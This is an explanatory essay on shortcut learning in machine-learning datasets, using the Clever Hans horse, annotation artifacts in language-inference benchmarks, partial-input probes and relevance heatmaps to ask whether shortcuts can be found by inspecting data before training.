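# Shortcut features in training datasets, and whether inspecting the data could have revealed them before training

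## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test does not show it

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves a task using an accidental regularity in its training data instead of the property its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neural network that labels cows correctly on grass but not on a beach. The network had come to depend on the grass, which appears in most photographs of cows. Researchers have often found such shortcuts only after training a model, which raises the question of whether they could have found them earlier by examining the data. Psychologists had encountered the same problem in a horse a century earlier.

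### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching a horse named Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. By 1904 Hans could apparently add fractions, name the day of the week for a given date and spell words, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Von Osten charged no admission, and some other people got right answers from Hans while he was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, declared that they had found no tricks and called for a serious investigation.

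Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that autumn and described them in *Clever Hans* (1911; German edition 1907). He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. When Pfungst held up number cards so that nobody present could read them, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers. In tests with large blinders, Hans gave 6% correct answers when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could.

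Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. After asking a question, the person leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed, their head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre. Once Pfungst knew the sign, he could give it on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times.

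Pfungst also suggested how the horse had learned this. The pins, balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, while the teacher's final movement always came just before the carrot. The account is plausible, but nobody had kept a record of the lessons to check it against.

Honest and fairly expert people missed the sign partly because those who gave it did not know they were giving it. Pfungst himself gave it for some time before he noticed. The September commission had assigned different members to watch von Osten's head, eyes and hands, but they were looking for the kind of signal that trainers use. Stumpf later admitted that he had expected a faint whisper, if anything, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had overlooked. Some earlier tests were of the right kind but too poorly controlled to settle anything. When Hans wore a smaller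 pair of blinders, which von Osten had altered, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether the horse had peered over the edge, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that sight did not matter. Even after Stumpf published the explanation, spectators who knew what movement to look for said they could see nothing.

At the exhibitions, the questioner nearly always knew the answer, so the jerk of the head coincided with the right number. More exhibitions of the same sort would have added more successes without showing which of the two Hans was following.

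### Ordinary and shifted tests

Machine learning developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This held-out part is an ordinary test set, also called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Its examples come from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same accidental patterns. In a shifted test set, someone has removed or reversed the link between a suspected shortcut and the label, which is the answer the model should give.

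Geirhos and colleagues use this distinction to sort the decision rules that a model might learn. Some rules fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on an ordinary test set. This is overfitting, which an ordinary test is designed to catch. Of the rules that pass both, some keep working when conditions change in ways that people consider irrelevant to the task. The rest are shortcuts, which work on data collected like the training set but fail when an accidental regularity of that set is absent. The core feature is the property that the task was meant to test, such as the shape of a lesion or the meaning of a sentence.

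Their demonstration uses training pictures in which every star sat at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the objects moved elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least two other rules would also have passed the ordinary test: classifying by shape, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. *Shortcuts*, an article three of the researchers published in the magazine The Gradient that year, concludes that there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape rather than location. That is right about the pictures but less so about the network, because a footnote in their longer paper adds that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Someone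 who knew that a network had this design could have ruled out the location shortcut before training.

An ordinary test can miss a shortcut completely. For example, a test might use 1,000 images that show a disease (positives) and 1,000 that do not (negatives), where a small tag left by whoever took the picture appears on 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. A model that calls every tagged image positive and every untagged image negative is right about tagged positives and untagged negatives. If *p* is the share of positives with a tag and *n* the share of negatives with one, its accuracy is ½*p* + ½(1 − *n*), which is 90% here. A model that uses the shape of the lesion and is right 90% of the time, with or without a tag, would get the same score.

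| Test set | Positives with tag | Negatives with tag | Accuracy of tag rule | Accuracy of shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Shifted: tag at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Shifted: link reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The two rules get the same score on the ordinary set. Collecting two million images at the same rates would not change any figure in the table, which fits the observation of Geirhos and colleagues that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear as datasets grow. Pfungst's trials correspond to the rows of the table. The exhibitions were the ordinary test, a questioner who did not know the answer broke the link between posture and answer, and one who deliberately straightened up at the wrong moment made his posture signal a wrong answer.

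The ordinary test set contains some evidence against the tag rule. In 200 of the 2,000 images, the presence or absence of the tag suggests the wrong label, so the tag rule gets those images wrong and all the others right. Anyone who sorted the errors by tag would see this at once, but they would first have to think of the tag. If the tag appeared on all the positives and none of the negatives, there would be no such images, and the tag rule would score 100%.

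A learner does not need a defect to end up with the shortcut. Suppose shape is harder to judge and gives the right answer only 80% of the time, independently of the tag within each class. The tag will then be right and the shape wrong in 18% of the images, while the shape will be right and the tag wrong in 8%. The most accurate way to combine the two on ordinary data is therefore to follow the tag whenever they disagree, which means always following the tag. The best possible model on the ordinary test would score 90% there and 50% once the tags were random, although shape alone would still give 80%.

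### Three questions in one

"Could it have been anticipated?" runs together three questions, and a person can answer one of them without being able to answer the others.

- Listing: could someone have written the regularity down before training?
- Use: could someone have known that the model would rely on it?
- Wrongness: could someone have known that relying on it was a mistake?

An inspector can list only the cues they can perceive and think to record. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, from a personal communication rather than a published experiment, about rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. Photographs of every wall would not have recorded the smell. A list can also be long and of little help. Hans's critics had proposed many possible cues: von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, his eye movements, his hand going into the carrot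 pocket, body odour and rays from the brain.

Pfungst had to try many movements on the horse to find out which ones mattered. Neither putting a hand in the carrot pocket nor moving the head from side to side had any effect. Raising the head or the elbow nearest the horse stopped the tapping. Anyone in the courtyard could have seen all of these movements, but no one could have worked out from a list of them which ones Hans responded to. It is disputed whether a good theory of horses, or of neural networks, would have made this possible.

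Whether it is wrong to rely on a clue depends on what people want from the answer. Reading posture got Hans his carrots, and it counted as a failure only because von Osten said that the horse could calculate. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have firm expectations about it. Grass is a good clue to cows for someone who will only photograph pastures. Similarly, someone who knows that the tag goes with the disease and that the model will use it may still need to find out whether the same tags will appear where the model will be used.

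### How far inspection goes

Inspection covers anything that people do with the data before they train the full model, and some methods take more work than others. The easiest is to look at some examples and read the records of how they were collected. That might be enough to find the tag, since someone who looked at ten positives and ten negatives would expect to see about nine tags in one group and one in the other. Looking at examples would fail if the shortcut were a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and Geirhos and colleagues report that networks do pick up patterns almost invisible to the human eye.

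Counting takes a little more work. It replaces an impression with a figure, such as 90% against 10%, and can cover millions of examples, but it requires distinct items to count. A computer can tally every word in a text dataset without being told which ones are suspicious. Counting is harder with images, which do not come divided into items.

Fitting a probe takes still more work. A probe is a small model that needs little compute, and the most useful kind for finding shortcuts is the partial-input probe, which gets only a part of the input that should not be enough for the task. If a probe can classify the medical images with the lesion covered, something outside the lesion predicts the label, and nobody had to think of tags beforehand to find this out. Geirhos and colleagues recommend similar baselines and mention a model that answered questions about a film without access to it.

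Pfungst did a similar experiment in the laboratory, taking the horse's place himself. He asked people to concentrate on one of four or six ideas, such as "up" or "no", and tried to name the idea from their slight head and eye movements. Over 350 trials with twelve people, he was right 73% of the time, while guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time at best. This showed that the movements could reveal the answer, but not that Hans had been using them. To show that, Pfungst needed the blinders and the false signals. A probe can likewise find a clue in the data, but it can't settle whether the full model will depend on that clue.

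The last step, which takes the most compute, is to train the full model and study what it does. This is no longer inspection, though the boundary is partly a matter of convention. A probe is itself a small training run, and if probes are allowed to keep growing, one will eventually amount to training the full model. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a dataset and still disagree on whether its shortcut was discoverable from the data, because one counts probes as inspection and the other counts them as training.

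There are four views on whether inspecting the data can reveal shortcuts before training. The first is that the clues were in the data, and careful reading, counting or a simple probe would have found them. The best evidence for this comes from language benchmarks, where the people who wrote the examples left habits of wording in them. The second is that any dataset contains too many regularities for a list to be of much use, and only a trained model shows which ones it relies on, as with the "Clever Hans" image classifiers. The third is that data and a theory of learning are enough together, because one can measure how reliably a feature predicts the label and estimate its availability, meaning how easily a given learner can extract it. The fourth is that data alone cannot separate a shortcut from a sound clue, however well one measures the feature or predicts its use, because the difference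 depends on facts about the task and the world that the dataset does not contain.

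## The view that the clues were in the data: annotation artifacts in language benchmarks

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model gets a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, *contradiction* means it cannot be, and *neutral* means it might or might not be. Many researchers in the 2010s considered the task a good test of language understanding, since a model that does it perfectly must handle negation, quantity, time and much else.

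The large datasets for this task are the best evidence for the view that people could have found shortcuts before training. They contain annotation artifacts, which are regularities that come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. Counting words reveals many of these artifacts, and a simple text classifier shows how well they predict the labels together.

### How crowdworkers wrote the sentences

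*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each a premise and a hypothesis. The premises were captions of Flickr photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption without seeing the photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about dogs in a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

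The team had four other people relabel about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed. This check was good at catching wrong labels, but it could not have caught an artifact, because an artifact makes no single label wrong. "The man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man inspecting a uniform, and the only problem is how often "sleeping" appears with the contradiction label.

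Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Its 387 writers also had to produce one correct, one possible and one incorrect hypothesis for each premise.

### Guessing the label from half of the input

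A label that describes how two sentences relate should not be predictable from one of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with a partial-input probe. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats text as a collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone, without the premises they were paired with. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. It still got 52.3% when the test premises came from genres absent from the training set, which suggests that the patterns it used had more to do with how people wrote hypotheses than with their subjects.

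In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). The table shows six of these datasets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
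| SPR | Templates filled in from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SICK | Rules that altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The probe did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets and no better on the other four. This helps the view that the clues were in the data, because a test that flagged every dataset would not help a designer distinguish between them. The largest gains relative to that baseline were on the two datasets whose hypotheses crowdworkers had written.

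A high score still needs interpreting. On SPR, the probe outscored the best published model, even though that model was given both sentences. But SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without context. Poliak and colleagues count this as a different kind of bias, since it reflects a fact about the world. In FN+, a dataset whose makers had replaced words with automatic paraphrases, the cue was probably bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 200 sentences and found that 88% of those the probe had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Counting words would not have revealed this, and they read the sentences only because the probe had done well without any obvious giveaway words.

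### Counting words

To find which words went with which label, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) turns this into the logarithm of p(label given word) / p(label). A word that is independent of the label scores zero. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs with only one of them gets the highest possible score, log 3, or about 1.10 in natural logarithms.

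In the count by Poliak and colleagues, "sleeping" occurs 108 times in hypotheses, and 88% of those hypotheses are contradictions. Its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with contradiction is log(0.88 / 0.333), or 0.97. However, a word that appears only once, in a contradiction, would score higher, at 1.10. To reduce this effect, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts. Adding 100 to the count of "sleeping" with each of the three labels gives 195 contradictions in 408 occurrences and lowers its score to 0.36.

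| Word | Occurrences | With contradiction | PMI from raw counts | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | 95 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Nobody | 52 | 52 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| a word that occurs once | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The adjusted scores are higher for words that are both common and predictive of a label. Gururangan and colleagues found that negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to include details that the premise had left open, using words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because".

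Hypothesis length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs, so pairs with this overlap were entailments about 96% of the time.

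Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The sample answers about the dogs replaced "dogs" with "animals", dropped the number, added "outdoors" and gave the puppies a purpose, and Gururangan and colleagues found all four devices in the workers' sentences. Anyone could have read the one-page instructions before training a model, and might well have guessed that workers would copy the examples, but not how much this would reveal about the labels. Even the most telling words were fairly rare, and the probe reached 67% by combining many weak clues.

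It is harder to say how much the full models depended on these clues. Gururangan and colleagues called the test examples their probe got right "easy" and the rest "hard". The best of the three models they retrained on SNLI scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, and the drop is consistent with that. But the probe gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise a good deal.

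*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports an experiment that appears to count against this view. Models trained on both MultiNLI sentences were tested with the premise removed. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 35.5%, about the same as always choosing the most common label. But a missing premise is unlike anything in BERT's training, so its answers to these inputs are weak evidence of how it handles normal ones.

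### From counts to a near-forecast

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, came closer to predicting use. They proposed three rules of thumb that a model might pick up from MultiNLI, all of which lead it to answer "entailment" too readily:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This gives the wrong answer when "The doctor was paid by the actor" comes with "The doctor paid the actor".
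- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

They then counted the training examples that supported and contradicted each rule. The rules are nested, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two. To test whether models had adopted the rules, they generated a test set called HANS from sentence templates. For each rule, it has 5,000 examples that fit the rule and 5,000 that break it, so guessing would get half of them right.

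| Rule | MultiNLI examples for | MultiNLI examples against | BERT on HANS, rule gives right answer | BERT on HANS, rule gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it always predicted that a sentence implied the version with its subject and object swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other researchers had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in grammatical tasks, so it probably represented the difference but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it.

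People could have predicted this from the counts. Only 261 examples contradicted the lexical overlap rule, and 133 of those had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". The design of the network was a less reliable guide. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested failed on all three rules. They had expected a model that ignores word order to learn the lexical overlap rule and one that works on grammatical trees to learn the constituent rule, but the tree-based model did slightly better on the constituent cases than two of the others.

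They also retrained the models after adding 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT then got nearly everything in HANS right and did no worse on MultiNLI. The improvement did not always extend to types of sentence left out of the added pairs, but the same network behaved very differently once the counts in the training data had changed.

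This was still not a forecast made from the data alone. By 2019 other researchers had already tested trained models and found signs that they used word overlap, and McCoy and Linzen had run a pilot study on one of the cases. The relevant pairs also made up only about 0.6% of MultiNLI. Someone had to think of word overlap before they could count it, and an inspector starting from the data would have found thousands of other patterns just as common. Researchers have since automated the search for such patterns, which produces longer lists of them.

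### Auditing a benchmark before its release

The same reasoning applies to questions about images and videos. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure called the Test-set Stress-Test, which withholds the image or video. They divide the benchmark's questions at random into five groups. They fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a mid-sized language model, on the text and correct answers of four groups and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been used once for testing. Every question is answered by a model that has neither seen the image or video nor trained on that question.

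For a multiple-choice question *x*, the bias score *s*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The average score over all questions estimates how much of the benchmark is solvable without looking.

A language model may get a question right because it already knows how tall refrigerators are, without having learned anything from the other questions. To separate this prior knowledge from what the model learns in fine-tuning, Brown and colleagues subtract its zero-shot score, measured before any fine-tuning, from its score afterward. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.25 before fine-tuning and 0.70 after, the increase of 0.45 comes from patterns in the benchmark.

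| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench build their questions from templates, and tallying the answers makes the patterns easy to see. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of about 3, so a model that has learned the average can estimate their size closely with little use of the video.

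The procedure took about 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench and 14 minutes for MMMU on a single high-end graphics processor. A simpler version, which uses a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and hand-written features, trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. The computation required is therefore a poor reason to skip the procedure. The results vary between runs, however, with the gain on CV-Bench ranging from about 13 to 18 points.

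Brown and colleagues applied the test to benchmarks, but the patterns also matter for training. They fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could have made most of that gain without learning to use the video.

### Removing the questions that give themselves away

Once every question has a bias score, a designer can remove the most biased ones. Brown and colleagues propose doing this with an adapted version of AFLite, an algorithm that other researchers used to build the language benchmark WinoGrande. AFLite trains classifiers on random parts of a dataset, tests them on the rest, removes the examples they most reliably get right, and starts again. The repetition matters because each removal changes the remaining patterns. For example, Gururangan and colleagues note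 that if someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn from that instead.

Deleting any questions from a benchmark changes its scores, so Brown and colleagues compared each deletion with deleting the same number of questions at random. They looked at the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. This gap should widen if the remaining questions require the video.

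The filters they wrote by hand for each type of question had the clearest effect. These removed 54% of VSI-Bench and widened the gap for the fine-tuned video model from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4 on average. The automated procedure, run within each type of question, produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7, against 12.2 to 12.4 for random deletion. On MMMU, where the audit had found little, removing the 100 highest-ranked questions changed the gap from 6.7 to 7.5, which was within the range of the random deletions. So the scores do help identify questions that a model can answer blind, at least where such patterns exist, although people who had studied the benchmark identified them better. Only 68 of the 200 questions that the language model selected for removal were among the random forest's 1,000.

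### Why it took so long

If these clues were easy to find, somebody should have found them quickly. But SNLI came out in August 2015, and the paper by Gururangan and colleagues did not appear until March 2018. In between, SNLI became a leading benchmark, and the makers of MultiNLI reused its procedure.

Researchers already had a way to find these artifacts when SNLI appeared in 2015. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, they were testing how well a model did with the question alone. The 2015 paper on VQA, a major dataset for the task, reported such question-only baselines. The dataset's second version, in 2017, paired each question with similar images that had different answers, to make the question alone less useful. There had also been a warning in research on inference. A 2014 paper by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier found that negation and word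 overlap strongly predicted the label in SICK, an older inference dataset. Gururangan and colleagues mention this finding, while Bowman and colleagues cite the paper only for the accuracy it reported.

They also came very close to running the probe themselves. One of their classifiers had a feature for every word and word pair in the hypothesis, along with features that compared the two sentences. They removed some groups of features to see what each contributed, but did not report a run with the hypothesis features alone. In 2016 a Stanford student, Leonid Keselman, tried a model that used only the hypothesis for a course project and found that it did well, as his teacher Christopher Potts records in the slides *Natural Language Inference*.

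The artifacts were found late because people had not thought to look, or had looked for something else, not because they were hard to find. Williams and colleagues did check whether workers had been lazy, by counting how many hypotheses differed from the premise only by a deletion. They found 0.9%, down from 2.5% in SNLI, and took this kind of figure as a sign of quality. Like the commission that watched von Osten for the signals that circus trainers use, they were checking for a different problem. Bowman, who had helped build both datasets, later co-authored the paper by Gururangan and colleagues.

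A careful reader of a few examples could have formed a suspicion worth checking by counting words, but nothing firmer. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) think that artifacts are visible only across a whole dataset, which is a little too strong. The 2015 SNLI paper prints five random examples, and the two contradictions among them contain "sleeping" and "driving", both of which are on Poliak and colleagues' later list of giveaway words. The MultiNLI paper prints six random examples, and both contradictions contain a negation, but so does one of the neutral sentences.

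### Choosing what to withhold

A more lasting objection is that a probe tests only the part of the input that somebody has chosen to leave in. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial version of SNLI in which they hid the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
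| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so either code word on its own leaves all three labels equally likely. A probe that learns from the code word in one sentence can do no better than chance, but a model with both sentences can score 100% without understanding either. Lexical overlap is a natural example of the same problem, since the hypothesis alone doesn't reveal whether its words come from the premise.

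They also looked for such cases in the real SNLI. BERT, given only the hypothesis, labelled 70.1% of examples correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. With the word "camera", for instance, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because the training set contains many captions of children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. But the word is still part of the premise, so some of the 15% may reflect sensible guesses about the rest of the caption.

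A poor score from a probe therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. SWAG, a benchmark about how a described scene continues, used wrong answers selected so that simple and partial-input classifiers would fail, yet BERT solved it easily soon afterwards. Feng and colleagues add that nobody can list every shortcut a model might use, since a complete list of tests would amount to a program that solves the task. Inspection therefore can't establish that no shortcuts are left. This limits the view but doesn't refute it, because inspection can still establish that particular shortcuts are present, and it would have established a lot for SNLI and MultiNLI.

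### Language models that can guess the missing part

Partial-input probes have become harder to interpret as language models have improved. A classifier like fastText starts with no knowledge of the world, so it can only have learned its answers from the dataset. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU correctly without the images, although Brown and colleagues found that a smaller model could learn almost nothing from the benchmark's text. They attribute GPT-4o's success mostly to prior knowledge.

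Some newer benchmarks still have artifacts like those in SNLI. MMMU-Pro's creators first removed the MMMU questions that language models could answer without the image. Each question has ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro from the options alone. The researchers suspect that the growing use of language models to write the wrong options makes the problem worse. If so, the models' writing habits now create artifacts as the crowdworkers' habits did in SNLI.

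A model may also infer the missing question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave only the answer options to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning improved the models' accuracy on these inputs about half the time, and in the written steps the models often reconstructed the question. The researchers therefore argue that success on partial inputs is not always a sign of a flaw in the dataset.

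*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, includes an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because the list suggests a question about recycling. The toolkit has language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. If it does, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the options contain a superficial cue.

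## The view that only a trained model shows what it uses: Clever Hans predictors

Counting words and withholding part of the input both require someone to choose what to count or withhold. On the second view, people will usually choose wrongly, and the practical way to find a shortcut is to train a model and study what it relies on. The arguments for this view are that a dataset holds more regularities than anyone can list, that machines can use signals that people don't perceive, and that the same data can produce models that rely on different things.

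### Too many regularities to list

A full list of features would be very long, because features combine. A text dataset with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs of words and 167 billion triples. The list would have to include combinations because two words together can reveal a label that neither reveals alone, as in the artificial dataset that Feng and colleagues built. Many pairs will also seem informative by chance. Even if none of the 50 million pairs were related to the label, a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would flag about 50,000 of them. For photographs, it isn't even clear what items the list would contain.

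A trained model already relies on some of these regularities, so studying it could shorten the search. The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which named models that rely on shortcuts after the horse. It studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises hand-designed features of small image patches and separates the classes with a linear rule. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

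The network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that do not.) But on horses they were almost equal, with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The two classifiers recognised horses in different ways. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, because they came from the same online collection, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse. Like Pfungst's false signals,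 these edits show that the classifier used the clue, not just that the clue was there.

The tag can explain only part of the 80.5%, since four-fifths of the horse photographs did not have one. The classifier also used the hurdles that appear in many pictures of riding competitions.

### From heatmaps to strategies

The researchers noticed the tag through layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a model's output among the pixels of the image. If *f*(*x*) is the output for image *x*, such as its score for "horse", each pixel *p* gets a relevance *R*ₚ, and these add up to the output:

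Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. A neuron *j* with relevance *R*ⱼ passes it to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, then

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ ) *R*ⱼ

where *k* runs over all the neurons that feed into *j*. For example, if a neuron with relevance 8 received a contribution of 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 2. At the end all the relevance lies on the pixels, and a heatmap displays it. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Those of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which led the researchers to look at the photographs more closely.

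Since reading heatmaps one by one is slow, they also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It shrinks every heatmap to the same small size, links each one to those most similar to it, and looks for groups with few links between them. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* records which heatmaps are linked and *D* records how many links each has. If the heatmaps form four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a jump after the fourth-smallest suggests about four groups.

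In the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, SpRAy found four strategies: relying on a horse and rider, on hurdles, on a tag in an upright photograph and on a tag in a wide one. Clustering the photographs themselves in the same way produced only one main group. The comparison was uneven, so this difference is not clear evidence that the model revealed something the data did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues had shrunk the photographs to 20 by 20 pixels, which would make a small line of text almost impossible to detect. They shrank the heatmaps by adding up the relevance within each cell, so a strongly highlighted tag would still stand out.

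SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels along the edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue bands above and below, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. Of the other ways they tried to make the pictures square, filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most. The bands were not in the published dataset, because the researchers added them when preparing the images for the network, but anyone who looked at the prepared images could have seen them.

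### Whether a reader could have found the tag

One objection to this view is that the horse tag was legible text, so a person could have read it before any model was trained. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that a very attentive person might have noticed it, but they suppose that nobody did because people checking photographs of horses look at the horses. They say it went unnoticed for almost a decade.

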